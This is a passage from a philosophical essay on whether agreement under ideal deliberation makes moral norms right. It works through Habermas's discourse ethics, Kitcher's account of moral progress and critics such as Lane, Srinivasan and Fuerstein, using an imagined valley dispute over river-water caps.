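A large experiment in the United States has since tested part of Sanders and Young's claim about how people behave. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 people into 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned each group a number of women, from none to five, and a decision rule, either majority or unanimity. Each group had to choose the most just way to redistribute money that its members would later earn at a task they didn't yet know about. The choice would apply to their own earnings, and they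 were also to think of it as a rule for society at large. The groups talked for 25 minutes on average and then voted by secret ballot. The researchers recorded each person on a separate track to measure exactly how long everyone spoke.

With equal participation, each person would take 20 percent of the time. The table gives the average share per person in the mixed groups.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimous rule: each woman | Unanimous rule: each man |
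|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a woman alone with four men would have spoken for a little over three minutes of a 25-minute discussion, and each of the men for nearly five and a half. The gap disappeared only in groups with four women. Karpowitz and colleagues had expected it to disappear with three, and suggest that the result for three-woman groups may be noise. Under unanimous rule, a lone woman spoke almost as much as each of the men in her group.

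The researchers conclude that unanimity helps whichever sex is in the minority, and so widens the gap when the minority is male. The figures also allow a less dramatic reading. Under unanimity, each woman took between 17 and 18 percent of the speaking time, however many women there were. Much of the gap widened because fewer men shared the remaining time.

The gap in speaking time remained when the researchers took account of how egalitarian people were beforehand and whether they already agreed with most of their group. This suggests that the women weren't quiet just because somebody else had already made their point. Afterwards, each person named the most influential member of the group, and those who had talked more got more votes. Nearly 70 percent of the women got none, compared with just over 60 percent of all participants.

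Mendelberg and colleagues went back to the recordings to study interruptions. They counted an interruption as positive if it supported the speaker and negative if it objected or changed the subject. They estimate that under majority rule, about 70 percent of men's interruptions of women were negative in the groups with the fewest women, and less than 20 percent in the groups with the most. Men's experience of being interrupted hardly varied. Tone is difficult to judge, and a second coder agreed with the first about negative interruptions in only 79 percent of the cases they both examined. But the political scientist Laura Mattei found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in an all-male Senate committee's hearings on David Souter's nomination to the Supreme Court. Female witnesses interrupted the senators once for every three times the senators interrupted them, while male witnesses interrupted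 about as often as they were interrupted.

These results don't cover every kind of inequality. The participants came from two places in the United States, and the researchers recruited only non-Hispanic white people because studying race would have required many more groups. Each combination of conditions had between six and ten groups, so the individual percentages are rough. Speaking time is a fair measure of whether people get the chance to speak, but not of how good their arguments are. A fisher may need only two minutes to give a decisive objection to a rule.

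The effect of the decision rule is partly encouraging for Habermas and Kitcher. Both ask what everyone could accept, and the experiment suggests that people give an outnumbered woman more opportunity to take part when they need her agreement. But Karpowitz and colleagues also note that unanimity can put pressure on a minority to go along with the group. The last fisher to hold out may be heard politely and at length, then agree because it is late and everyone is looking at her.

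### Assemblies with moderators

Organisers of larger deliberations try to prevent such problems with moderators, balanced briefing papers and participants chosen by lot. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer a questionnaire, discuss the issues in small moderated groups, question experts, and answer the questionnaire again. James Fishkin, the American political scientist who devised the format, ran one with colleagues in 2019 called America in One Room. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues, and a control group answered the same questions without attending. Compared with the control group, the participants' views moved closer together across party lines, and they came to dislike the other party less.

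The control group makes it unlikely that the news or the passage of time caused the change, but it can't separate the effect of the arguments from that of the briefing papers, the moderators or dinner with a stranger from the other party. The comparison also doesn't show whether the participants' views improved, since opinions would also have converged if the more confident people in each group had swayed the others.

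The Citizens' Convention on Climate, which Kitcher praised in his conversation with Justice Everywhere, met from October 2019 to June 2020. The French government asked the convention's members how to cut the country's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from their 1990 level by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals "without filter", but he rejected three of the 149, including a speed limit of 110 kilometres an hour on motorways. The government and parliament later weakened or dropped others.

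The failure here was in who had power over the result. The conversation itself may still have gone well, since a president's rejection doesn't make a good proposal worse. But the government also chose the question, so the members spent nine months on how to meet a target that somebody else had set. People in that position may also limit their proposals to what they think the government will accept. If they do, their agreement reflects what they thought they could get, which may differ from what they would have thought right.

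### When nobody complains

Moderators can help people who aren't given a chance to speak, but they are less useful when the people a rule disadvantages have no complaint to make. The American philosopher William James hoped that "the cries of the wounded" would keep moral philosophers from error. Kitcher finds this too optimistic, because others often ignore the cries and the wounded sometimes don't cry. In each of his three historical cases, some of the people affected accepted others' view of them. Some slaves believed they were inferior, many women were content to look after the home, and some gay people were ashamed of their desires.

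He calls this false consciousness. The phrase comes from an 1893 letter by Friedrich Engels, where it describes a thinker who doesn't know what really moves him. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* quotes Kitcher's definition, which has three parts. The community's morality treats certain "ideals of the self" as right for one group and wrong for another. Some people in the second group could do well by pursuing those ideals. At least some of them accept that the ideals are not for them. An ideal of the self is a conception of who one might be, which people use to work out what matters most in their lives.

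Suppose everybody in the valley believes that women aren't suited to running a fishing boat, and licences pass from father to son. The council holds a carefully run meeting about the licences. Half of those present are women, and they get half of the speaking time. When the chair asks whether anyone objects to the custom, no one does. The men try hard to see the matter from the women's side, and they find the women content. Kitcher admits that sympathetic men could understandably conclude that the custom is permissible. Their sympathy even makes the mistake more likely, since a man who gave less weight to what the women said might have kept wondering about the custom.

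If two or three women object, people treat their neighbours' contentment as evidence against them. Kitcher notes that defenders of the old order portrayed the early campaigners for women's opportunities as monstrous half-women betraying their sex.

His remedy is a permanent process that reviews which ideals a society thinks suitable for whom, without waiting for complaints. It would work under the same conditions of inclusion, good information and mutual engagement as any other moral inquiry. The most urgent assumptions to review are those that, if unwarranted, are causing the most suffering and confinement. Where people disagree about what would happen without a restriction, those who want it lifted should be free to try living without it. For example, the council could offer licences to three women for two seasons and see whether their boats come back.

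This advice is sensible in a society where some people already have doubts. It works less well in the extreme case, where everyone agrees with the restriction. The reviewers then share the belief they are supposed to examine, and will probably consider it among the least urgent on the list. The experiment would also lack willing participants, because no woman in the valley wants a boat.

### Does the remedy need an outside standard?

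Lane's *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* raises a more basic objection. On one reading of Kitcher, a change counts as moral progress only because the right kind of conversation would produce and keep it, and there is no further fact for the conversation to get right. Lane asks why, on that reading, anyone should review a practice that nobody complains about.

He first sets aside the easier cases. If some women protest and the others ignore them, the fault is exclusion, which Kitcher's method already covers. And much of what people call false consciousness consists of factual mistakes. People may think a custom is natural or inevitable when it isn't, or mistake the interests of one class for those of everybody. They may also act on a belief in ways that seem to confirm it. A society that thinks women are too unintelligent to educate will leave them uneducated, and their lack of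 education will then seem to support the belief. Kitcher's requirement of good information deals with all of these mistakes.

The remaining case is a belief that seems self-evident to people only because they learned it under bad conditions, for example from men whose authority nobody could question. It is hard to show that this origin discredits the belief. A woman might learn exactly how she came to think that boats are for men, and reply that she would have thought so anyway. One could answer that the way she learned it was a poor guide to the moral facts, but on this reading of Kitcher there are no moral facts apart from the conversation. One could also answer that an ideal conversation would condemn how she was brought up, but it might do that and still endorse the belief, since a belief taught in a bad way can be acceptable.

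Lane also considers Buchanan's argument that people who defer too much to authority risk doing wrong or harming themselves. Kitcher could say that the valley should review its customs to reduce this risk. But the risk exists only if there is a standard for what counts as going wrong. So Kitcher must either accept that nobody has a duty to look for problems when no one has complained, or appeal to a standard of what is right from outside the conversation. Lane prefers to give up the duty, because he thinks individuals can hardly ever recognize a moral problem unless somebody tells them about it.

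That choice has the ugly implication that a society has a moral problem if it bullies its women but fails to silence them, and no problem if it trains them so well that none can imagine another life. On this view, the more thoroughly a group shapes the people below it, the less it has to answer for. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has a strong reason to reject the view.

Kitcher has a better reply than Lane allows. His principles refer to what an ideal conversation *would* conclude, and the women's silence at the meeting is only evidence, perhaps poor evidence, about that. If they would object once they knew how women fare as skippers elsewhere, the custom is already problematic by Kitcher's own standard, whether or not anyone has noticed. A review is a way to find out whether they would object, and the valley has the same reason to hold one as to check the river gauge.

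The reply covers most real cases, because people who accept a restriction nearly always have some false beliefs about what would happen without it. But Kitcher requires only the best *available* information, and if no woman anywhere has run a boat, nobody has the information that would change these women's minds. It is also unclear which women the ideal conversation includes. Women with their present wishes and a few more facts might still say that boats are not for them, while women who had grown up with every option open might find that absurd. To prefer the second group's answer, Kitcher has to say that their upbringing is better, and he can't use the conversation to show that without first deciding who takes part in it.

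Jaeggi's view faces a similar difficulty. Although she was one of Kitcher's critics, she too judges progress by the process that leads to it. Fuerstein (2025) argues in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony* that her account can't support definite judgements about which changes are progress unless it privileges liberal values.

### What a unanimous vote can hide

Imagine that everyone in the valley votes for a cap of 60 percent, which is more than the fishers said they could live with. The minutes record four fishers' votes in favour but not the reasons for them. One fisher votes for the cap because the hydrologist has convinced him that the fish will survive. Another is tired of arguing and wants to go home. A third tried twice to object and gave up when the growers talked over her. A fourth has never considered that people like him could ask for more than the growers leave.

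Only the first of these votes is much evidence that the rule is right. To tell the votes apart, someone would have to find out who got to speak, what each person knew, what they feared, and how they had learned what to expect from life. Habermas's rules and Kitcher's conditions cover these matters. Unless those rules and conditions are met, even unanimous agreement shows very little, so much of the support that the theory seems to get from agreement comes from them.

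Srinivasan points out that people in Kitcher's ideal conversation must deeply respect one another, and so must already accept that they are moral equals. Kitcher's method therefore contains a moral principle from the start. As Testini reads his reply, Kitcher more or less grants this but says that the principle belongs to morality as such, because morality's original task of making people more responsive to one another already involved an early form of respect and equality.

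Testini is not satisfied, and he seems right. Morality has probably picked up other functions since the Stone Age, and in modern democracies people also use moral talk to divide themselves into camps. Kitcher needs a reason to put the oldest function first. It does not seem enough that this function helped groups survive and flourish, because an aggressive society of slaveholders might do the same, and we could reasonably ask whether that was good. He would do better to say, as Benhabib does, that equal respect is a moral premise people have to bring to the conversation.

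## Does agreement make a norm right, or only indicate that it is?

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro defines the pious as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. If they love it because it is pious, their love is only a sign of piety, and Euthyphro still has to explain what piety is. If their love makes it pious, they could have made anything pious, even murder, by loving it.

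We can ask the same question about the people of the valley instead of the gods. Suppose all 650 have fully met Habermas's or Kitcher's conditions and accepted the halving rule. On the evidential reading, they accepted it because it was right. On the constitutive reading, it is right because people in those conditions would accept it.

Walden (2015), in *The Euthyphro Dilemma*, explains why both answers leave people uneasy. We want morality to be "humane", growing out of human life and within our reach, but also "aspirational", able to guide us to become better than we are. If our attitudes make norms right, morality clearly grows out of human life, but it is hard to see how it could correct us. Norms that are right whatever anybody thinks could correct us, but we may have no way to find out what they are.

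### How agreement could make a norm right

Habermas (1998) asked in what sense moral judgements could still count as knowledge once their religious foundation had collapsed. He had earlier explained both truth and moral rightness as what people would agree on under ideal conditions. In *Truth and Justification* (1999), he stopped explaining truth this way. If every hydrologist, with the best instruments and unlimited time, concluded that an underground lake feeds the river, they could still be wrong, because whether the lake exists does not depend on their agreement.

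Habermas kept the old account for rightness. The halving rule doesn't have to match a hidden object in the way the hydrologists' theory has to match the lake, so a norm that everyone would accept under ideal conditions has no further test to pass. He thought other people's objections test moral claims much as the world's behavior tests factual theories. A meeting that leaves out the fishers therefore lacks both useful information and their acceptance, which is part of what makes a rule right.

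Kitcher reaches a similar position by defining moral truth in terms of moral progress, whereas people usually think of progress as getting closer to the truth. He likes William James's phrase that truth "happens to an idea". On his account, a moral statement such as "Lying is wrong" is true if the matching command, "Don't lie", was adopted through a progressive change and would survive an indefinite sequence of further progressive changes.

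If a moral statement is true only once a progressive change has introduced the command, then "slavery is wrong" was not yet true when nobody had condemned slavery. Kitcher's *Afterthoughts* (2012) has a better version, in which a statement is true if people *would* adopt it in a progressive change and then keep it. On that version, slavery could have been wrong before anyone noticed that it was.

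The indefinite sequence also helps with Walden's puzzle. The philosopher Allen Wood thinks that moral inquiry stays open only if there are moral facts independent of us, since otherwise we could settle any question by agreeing. Walden suggests that a procedure that had to go on indefinitely could keep inquiry open just as well. Even with no moral facts outside the procedure, the valley's present agreement could then always be mistaken, because a later stage might overturn it.

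The answer depends on what makes a change progressive. In 2012 Kitcher argued that moral practice improves when it performs its functions better, and that its original function was to remedy altruism failures. He allowed that where only one function is at stake, someone with the right knowledge could discover what would work. But functions can conflict. Early rules for sharing served equality. The division of labour that followed gave morality the further function of widening what people could do with their lives, which often favoured the talented. Kitcher held that everyone must decide together how to weigh these functions against each other, and concluded that there is "no source of ethical truth outside the decisions of the community".

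In Kitcher's 2012 theory, one could tell from the facts how well a rule performed any one function, and agreement was needed mainly to balance the functions against one another. By 2021 he was defining progress by what ideal conversations would endorse, so in the later theory agreement seems to make norms right even where only one function is at stake.

### Can a procedure make progress matter?

In *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, Lane reads the later theory this way. He takes his term from Rawls's pure procedures, such as an evening of fair bets. On this reading, any change would be progressive if it came from the right conversation. Unlike an evening of betting, the conversation need never end. Lane sees attractions in this view. People could know how to make progress without first knowing the ultimate goal of morality, and historians could explain the success of some reforms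 by how closely the reformers had followed the procedure.

Lane says Kitcher's theory must explain why people are obliged to make progress and why progress matters in itself, without appealing to any standard outside the procedure. Kitcher has trouble explaining the obligation when false consciousness keeps everyone from complaining. Lane thinks it is even harder for him to explain why progress matters in itself. Putting Lane's books in alphabetical order matters too little to be moral progress, whereas the abolition of slavery mattered so much that nobody can intelligibly call it anything else. If progress is only a procedure, Kitcher still has to explain where that importance comes from.

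Kitcher can say that the conversation serves a need people have had since the first human bands, because their limited altruism makes it hard to live together. But the need might be to avoid quarrels, or it might be to become more responsive to one another for its own sake. Avoiding quarrels is a matter of prudence, and a conversation that served only this need would make life in the valley quieter without making it morally better. Becoming more responsive for its own sake is already a moral aim, so a conversation that served it would be a means to something outside the procedure.

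When Buchanan drew much the same distinction, Kitcher answered with a medical comparison, in which social tension is the symptom and the limits of our altruism are the disease that people have to treat. But growers who can keep the fishers quiet face no social tension, so the comparison doesn't answer Buchanan's question about why the strong should want a cure.

Lane remains hopeful, pointing out that money and marriages exist only because people take part in shared practices, yet it is a plain fact that a particular couple is married. Perhaps moral facts are like this, and matter because people could no longer make sense of their lives without the practice that creates them. The comparison shows how agreement can create facts. But people can also ask whether a currency or a marriage law is good, and they would want to ask the same about a morality made this way.

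### The reasons people give

A fisher who is asked why the 80 percent cap is wrong will say that it ruins twenty families, not that people would reject it after a full and fair conversation. She would reject it because of the ruin, so the ruin seems to be what makes the cap wrong.

Srinivasan made this objection in a 2012 review of Kitcher's *The Ethical Project*. Kitcher explained the growth of women's rights partly by what people learned about women's wishes and partly by traditionalists' desire for a quieter life. Srinivasan replied that this might explain how feminism arose, but that feminism is justified "because of the equality of men and women".

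Michael Smith, in *Function and Truth in Ethics*, uses the point against Kitcher's definition of truth. He takes Kitcher's progress to be the removal of whatever interferes with cooperation. But people cooperate quite well while ignoring huge amounts of pain, especially in animals. It would then be true only that relieving pain is good as far as cooperation requires, not that relieving it is good wherever it occurs. Smith also imagines men who give up just enough power to keep women cooperating, while both sexes sincerely say that they are equals. This arrangement might last forever, yet the belief that keeps it stable would be false by Kitcher's definition, as Smith reads it.

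Kitcher can reject Smith's reading because he says morality's function is to cure unresponsiveness, and ignoring an animal's pain is unresponsive whether or not it disturbs anyone's cooperation. The men Smith describes would also fail the 2021 requirement of mutual engagement. But the more Kitcher relies on this answer, the closer he comes to Srinivasan's view, because the change then counts as progressive because of how it treats women.

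Kitcher and Habermas could both give a more general reply. In football, a goal counts because the ball crossed the line, and the rules explain why crossing the line matters. A player who shouts that the ball was over the line gives the correct reason without needing to mention the rules. In the same way, the ruin of twenty families could be what makes the 80 percent cap wrong, while agreement explains why ruin counts for so much. The fisher would then be right to talk about the ruin and not about agreement.

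This makes the constitutive view consistent with how people argue. It is less convincing about suffering. The rules of football could have been different, but few people think that pain would stop counting if the participants in a conversation agreed that it didn't count. Defenders will say that no conversation under the right conditions could reach that agreement. That may be true, but it suggests that the conditions, rather than the agreement, explain much of what makes a norm right.

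### What the conditions already contain

*Habermasian Constructivism* (2020) asks whether the constraints on such a procedure are moral or non-moral. If they are moral, the theory assumes part of what it was meant to explain. Christine Korsgaard accepts moral constraints but argues that anyone who reasons and acts is committed to them. David Enoch replied that a sceptic might be content to be a "shmagent", who does nearly everything an agent does but without the commitments. The paper argues that Habermas escapes this objection because his principles (D) and (U) are not moral constraints.

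That would be an advantage if (U) followed from non-moral premises, but the attempts to derive it from them have failed. (U) also requires people to give weight to how a rule affects each person's interests, which sounds like a moral requirement to anyone who doesn't intend to do this.

Fuerstein finds a similar difficulty in Jaeggi's account, which explains progress as a kind of learning from experience. Supporters of Donald Trump or of Germany's far-right AfD party would say that experience has taught them to restrict immigration. Fuerstein thinks they are dangerously wrong, but he explains their failure to learn by pointing to what is morally and factually wrong with their views. We need some idea of where people ought to end up before we can call a change of mind "learning" or the "correction of a bias". Fuerstein suspects that the notion of progress depends on certain liberal commitments,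 including that everyone's interests count equally and that people's own judgement of how their lives are going has authority.

Kitcher's conversation also presupposes equal respect. Its defenders can admit this, as Benhabib does, and point out that the premise leaves much undecided, such as whether the valley should exempt young trees or how it should compensate fruit pickers for lost wages. Agreement could still make norms on these more particular questions right, so long as nobody claims that it also makes equal respect right.

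### Why idealise at all?

People prefer to read a river gauge in daylight, with the glass wiped clean, because that reading is more likely to match the water level. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) calls this sort of explanation the natural answer to why ideal conditions matter. Someone who thinks that our responses create the facts can't give that answer. If agreement makes a norm right, there is no independent fact for the agreement to match, so why should the agreement of informed and sympathetic people count for more than that of tired and ignorant ones? Enoch's later paper *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* observes that philosophers who hold such views rarely count all of our actual responses, and privilege some of them.

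One answer is that agreement makes a norm right, just as looking red to normal observers in daylight perhaps makes a ripe apple red. The apple need not have some deeper redness that daylight reveals. But people who believe in the river god would choose very different conditions for a moral conversation than others would, whereas any differences in the standard conditions people choose for colour are slight and matter little.

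A better answer is that accepting a rule itself requires information and freedom from coercion. A fisher who votes for the halving rule because she thinks it applies all year hasn't accepted the proposed rule, which applies only when the river is low. She needs that information to have an opinion about this rule. Similarly, if she votes yes because her landlord threatens her, she is acting out of fear and hasn't accepted the rule. So the constitutive view can justify both requirements without assuming that agreement tracks an independent fact about rightness.

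It can't justify mutual engagement in the same way. A selfish grower may know exactly what the halving rule would do for the fishers and still freely reject it, and that rejection is as much his own as anyone else's would be. To discount it, Kitcher needs a further reason to prefer the responses of sympathetic people.

His own reason is very close to the natural answer and comes from the three historical changes he studied. He first counted those changes as progress and then chose his conditions by their results, much as someone learns when to trust a river gauge by comparing its readings with the river's actual level.

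### When good conversations end differently

In the water-cap example, one ideal conversation might settle on 45 percent and another on 50, with no mistake in either. If agreement makes a cap right, both caps are right, although the valley can adopt only one.

The constitutive view can deal with this by counting a norm as right only if every ideal conversation would accept it, and as wrong only if every one would reject it. It would then be right for the farms to take no more than half their usual water, since both conversations accept that limit. There would be no right answer about whether the cap should be 45 or 50 percent, and the valley could choose either.

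Kitcher accepts gaps of this kind. He says that for some moral statements, neither the statement nor its denial would last through all further progress. Two traditions could then keep improving forever without converging, because their differences come from a conflict of functions that nobody can resolve. For example, one valley might always share its water equally, while another gave more to growers who bred hardier trees. Lane quotes Kitcher's view that a "periphery of pluralism" surrounds the core of ethical truth. Kitcher puts vague generalisations in the core, such as that it is right to tell the truth and wrong to start violence.

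This is reasonable to say about 45 and 50 percent, but it would be terrible to say about driving the fishers out of the valley, if the participants in some ideal conversations agreed to permit it. Kitcher expects the core to include what matters most, but nobody can hold all the conversations to check. The problem is worse for Habermas, who thinks people who argue about a moral question presuppose that it has a single right answer.

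An evidential view avoids this problem in principle. If two careful conversations reach different conclusions, at least one may have missed something, just as two careful juries can reach different verdicts on the same evidence. The view can also allow that, on some questions, the independent standard of rightness favors neither conclusion.

### If the world changed

Scientists may converge on one set of theories because the laws of nature presumably stay the same. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012), in *Reconstruction in Moral Philosophy?*, point out that the circumstances of moral life change. A white coat helps a polar bear in the Arctic but makes it easy to see when the snow melts. Similarly, rules that remedy altruism failures now may not do so later.

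They describe two futures. In one, a technology such as cold fusion ends all scarcity, and failures of altruism no longer do much harm. Moral norms would then have no function, like an organ a species no longer uses, although most people think the norms would still be true. In the other future, scarcity is extreme. If two people have enough food for only one to survive, both may die under a rule of equal sharing. Moral codes might keep changing with such circumstances forever, perhaps in cycles, and few or none of our present norms would count as true.

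Kitcher replies with the example of honesty. He assumes that people will go on living together, exchanging information and needing what others know. As long as they do, lying will generally mean failing one another, and a rule against it will survive. If those conditions ended, morality as a human project would end too, and self-sufficient angels would not need it. He grants that a single example doesn't settle the matter, and that some familiar maxims might not last.

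He could have said more by stating in the norm itself when it applies. The halving rule applies when the river falls below the mark, so it could go unused through a century of heavy rain without being refuted. A rule of equal sharing can likewise be limited to cases where sharing keeps everyone alive. Without such a limit, whether it is wrong to cheat the fishers this summer could depend on the climate a thousand years from now, which is hard to believe.

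### Agreement as evidence

The evidential view starts from the fact that people know different things, so including everyone affected can bring in people who notice flaws that others can't. Suppose the halving rule takes effect a week too late to protect the young fish. Only fishers could notice this flaw, and each has a 10 percent chance of doing so. A meeting without fishers will never find it, no matter how many growers attend. With five fishers, the chance that at least one will notice is 41 percent (1 − 0.9⁵), and with all twenty it is 88 percent (1 − 0.9²⁰).

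Inclusive conversation can also correct bias. A grower is likely to overestimate how much water his trees need, and a fisher to underestimate it, so each has a motive to check the other's figures. But this works only where people's biases differ. If everyone in the valley grew up with the same prejudice, a larger meeting just means more people repeating it, and the fishers' chances of noticing a flaw are no longer independent of one another.

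All this supports inclusion only if there is something for people to get right. The Spanish philosopher Cristina Lafont suggests a standard close to Habermas's own theory: whether a norm is equally in everyone's interest. She treats this as a matter of fact that people try to discover when they argue about the norm, so they could all agree and still be mistaken. López de Lizaga (2008), in *Ética del discurso y realismo moral*, explains that Lafont extends to morality the objections that created problems for Habermas's consensus theory of truth. He rejects her realism and defends a procedural way to distinguish rational agreement from a mere compromise of interests.

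Fuerstein counts a change as progress if it increases what he calls "deep satisfaction", a measure he takes from Dewey. People have deep satisfaction when they are content with how they live together, after reflecting on it with good information and some sympathy for one another. He values democracy and science as means to that end, because without them a society can't find out what frustrates its members or learn reliably from experience.

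Deep satisfaction overlaps with the ideal conversation, since both involve information, reflection and sympathy, but people can agree to a norm in good faith and still not be satisfied with it. The fishers might accept a cap of 50 percent on the best figures anyone has, and find after three dry years that they are miserable. Fuerstein can then say that the cap was worse than everybody thought. That is a more natural description than a constitutive view can give if it requires only the best *available* information. On such a view, the cap was right when the fishers agreed to it, or at least could become wrong only through a later conversation.

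### Has anyone detected a moral fact?

Kitcher objects to independent moral facts mainly because nobody has explained how we find out about them. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays when he saw a screen glow, and physicists can explain how the rays caused this. Kitcher contrasts this with John Woolman, an eighteenth-century American Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman did it, but wrote in his journal that he felt "afflicted in his mind". Thousands of his contemporaries did similar things without feeling troubled, and nothing about Woolman's feeling showed that it was the correct one. He became sure that slavery was wrong only after long discussions with other Quakers and with people who defended it.

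Kitcher concludes that Woolman restarted a conversation rather than discovered a fact. But the story fits the evidential view equally well. A person who has an uneasy feeling and can't tell whether to trust it has good reason to test it against what other people know and think.

Braddock and Rosenberg accept that a judgement isn't knowledge if we can see that we formed it unreliably, but they deny that Kitcher has shown why his opponents must explain how moral detection works. They have a point, because lacking an explanation of a method is different from having evidence that it fails. People used willow bark against pain long before anyone knew why it helped. Kitcher answers that we understand much better how we get other kinds of knowledge, and that believers in moral reality say so little about it that it is a mystery how anyone could detect it through sympathy.

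That complaint is fair against a moral reality we know nothing about except that it exists. It has much less force against Fuerstein's measure, because the fishers can report that they are miserable and their neighbours can see it. Kitcher could still ask how anyone detects that misery counts against a rule, but he would likewise have to explain why unresponsiveness is a disease that needs curing. So far neither side has much of an answer.

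The Euthyphro question may also have different answers for different parts of morality. Walden mentions natural law theorists who believed that some things are good or bad independently of anyone's will, including God's, but that only an act of will can create an obligation. Something similar seems right for the river. The ruin of twenty families counts against a rule whatever a meeting concludes, and a wide and honest conversation is a good way to find out which rules would cause it. But suppose every cap from 45 to 50 percent is fair to everyone, so that there is no other reason to choose 47. If the valley then agrees on 47, a farmer who takes 49 does wrong because of that agreement.

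## Must the affected people actually take part?

Suppose the valley never holds its meeting. Instead, a retired schoolteacher who taught nearly all of its 650 residents writes down what each resident would say about the halving rule, how the others would answer, and who would change their minds. She correctly concludes that all of them could accept the rule. Habermas would still want the residents to meet. Kitcher would welcome her work but would not let it settle the matter.

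### Why Habermas wants a real exchange

Kant would have let the schoolteacher judge alone. Habermas thinks Kant could do this only because he assumed that different people's reasoning is already in harmony, so that one person who reasons well speaks for everybody. Habermas thinks the only structure people share in advance is the general features of language, so they have to find out by arguing in public whether an interest is one they can all share.

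In the 1983 essay that set out discourse ethics, Habermas gives two more specific reasons. People distort one another's interests because they see them from their own position. A grower who tries to imagine what a fisher needs will probably think of lost income, because that is what he fears for himself. The best protection against this is for the fisher to speak, and Habermas treats each person as the last court of appeal on what is in his or her own interest.

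His other reason limits the authority this gives her. Other people's questions can change a person's account of what she needs, as they did for the farmer who found he could keep his trees alive on half the water. Likewise, a fisher who says a respectable family must own its boat may find she can't explain why sharing one would be a disgrace. Habermas wants practical discourse to test such accounts. He doesn't think one person alone can revise the values behind them, because those values belong to a whole community.

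A survey of the residents would meet the first demand but not the second, because it would record the fisher's answer before anyone had questioned it. In a conversation, the others can question her description, and she decides whether they have persuaded her. In his introduction to Habermas's book, McCarthy concludes that arguments in one person's head, including a theorist's, are "no substitute for real discourse". Habermas also applies the point to politics, criticising Marxists who let a vanguard act for society as though society were one large person, and who excuse the vanguard from answering to the people it claims to represent.

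Both reasons show only that the schoolteacher will probably go wrong. She might know her former pupils well enough to avoid the grower's mistake, and even to foresee which of them would stop caring about owning a boat.

### Separate judgements or a joint one

Habermas needs a further argument to show that a real exchange is more than a safeguard against error, and he might find one in the requirement that people accept a norm jointly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, McMahon (2000), in *Discourse and morality*, distinguishes two forms of joint acceptance. In weak dialogue, each person judges separately which norm would satisfy everyone's interests, and the judgements coincide. In strong dialogue, all those affected make a single judgement together. McMahon thinks Habermas is committed to strong dialogue, as is William Rehg, whose reading of (U) Habermas cites with approval.

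McMahon finds strong dialogue incoherent. One reason, which he also raises against (U), is that nobody has anything to judge until the others have judged. If he is right, only weak dialogue remains, and it makes meetings useful but not necessary. The residents could mail their verdicts to the town hall instead of meeting. The schoolteacher could reach the right verdict before any letters arrived, and the letters would only confirm it.

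Habermas can answer McMahon's objection. It works if each person has to answer the question "Is this rule valid?", since the answer depends on everybody else. But a fisher can instead ask whether she can accept what the rule would do to her and to the others, given the reasons she has heard. The rule is valid if everyone can answer yes. Two sisters deciding whether to buy a house together are in a similar position. Neither can decide alone that they will buy it, but each can consider whether she is willing to.

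On this reading, the fisher's answer is part of what makes the rule valid, so nobody else's answer can replace it. This gives her answer a larger role than weak dialogue does. It still doesn't prove that she has to give her answer aloud, because (U) refers to what she *could* accept, and the schoolteacher may know what that is.

### Speaking for people who are absent

Habermas can't insist that everyone be present, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no actual discourse could include everyone a norm affects. He therefore allows what he calls advocatory discourse, in which the participants imagine themselves into the positions of people who are missing and argue on their behalf. At the limit, two people might do this for everyone else, including the unborn. The entry concludes that dialogue then hardly differs from one person imagining what all the others would say,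 and that Habermas can no longer claim that dialogue gives better knowledge than solitary reflection.

This is right about the limiting case. Two growers on a porch, speaking for 648 other people, might do worse than the schoolteacher. But most meetings are less extreme, and the risk of error depends on how many people the participants have to imagine. Suppose an advocate must describe a neighbour's position on five points and has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each one right. She describes one absent neighbour without a mistake 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), two of them 35 percent of the time, and ten of them about half of one percent of the time. Not every mistake would change the verdict, but a meeting of 600 has far fewer absent people to misdescribe than a meeting of two.

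It also matters why people are absent. The valley's residents have to guess what future people would say, because the unborn can't come to the town hall. This doesn't entitle them to guess what the fishers would say, since the fishers can come. Similarly, a surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient on the assumption that he would agree, but this doesn't entitle her to assume the agreement of a patient who is awake.

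Living people can also correct their advocates. A fisher who was at sea during the meeting can read the minutes and say that the grower who spoke for her misrepresented her. The valley's residents can treat what he said as provisional until she has had a chance to respond. So Habermas still has a good reason to prefer a conversation where everyone who can speak takes part, but his contrast with Kant becomes a matter of degree.

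### A proposal or a ruling

Kitcher accepts from the start that people sometimes have to deliberate alone. He thinks individuals as well as societies can make moral progress by simulating a deliberation that meets his three conditions. He hopes that an education in joint discussion will prepare people to try to work out how a representative council would proceed when they have none to consult. A farmer who finds her neighbour's gate jammed open at three in the morning can't call a meeting, but she will probably decide better if she asks herself what the fishers and the neighbour would say than if she considers only her own convenience.

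Yet in his 2012 reply to critics, Kitcher wrote that no philosopher, however learned, wise or virtuous, "has the authority to pre-empt the collective discussion". He applied this to his own book, saying that nobody could fully justify its proposals until other people had considered and endorsed them. He still thought that philosophers who have worked through hard problems and know how varied human lives can be may have knowledge and skills that help the conversation. He was willing to call this expertise, as long as nobody confused it with an ability to discover the ethical truth alone.

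These two positions are compatible if a simulation produces a proposal or a temporary decision, and the community makes the final one. The schoolteacher should take her notebooks to the town hall and read from them. Some residents will say she has put their views better than they could have. Others may change their minds when they hear their own opinions read out.

It is less clear why she lacks authority if she has got everything right. In Kitcher's 2012 theory, there was nothing for her to get right where the functions of morality conflict, because only the community's decision could settle the matter. But his later principles refer to what an ideal conversation *would* endorse, and she has worked that out correctly. She doesn't lack any knowledge, so if she still may not decide for the valley, the reason must be something she owes her neighbours.

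### John Woolman's journal

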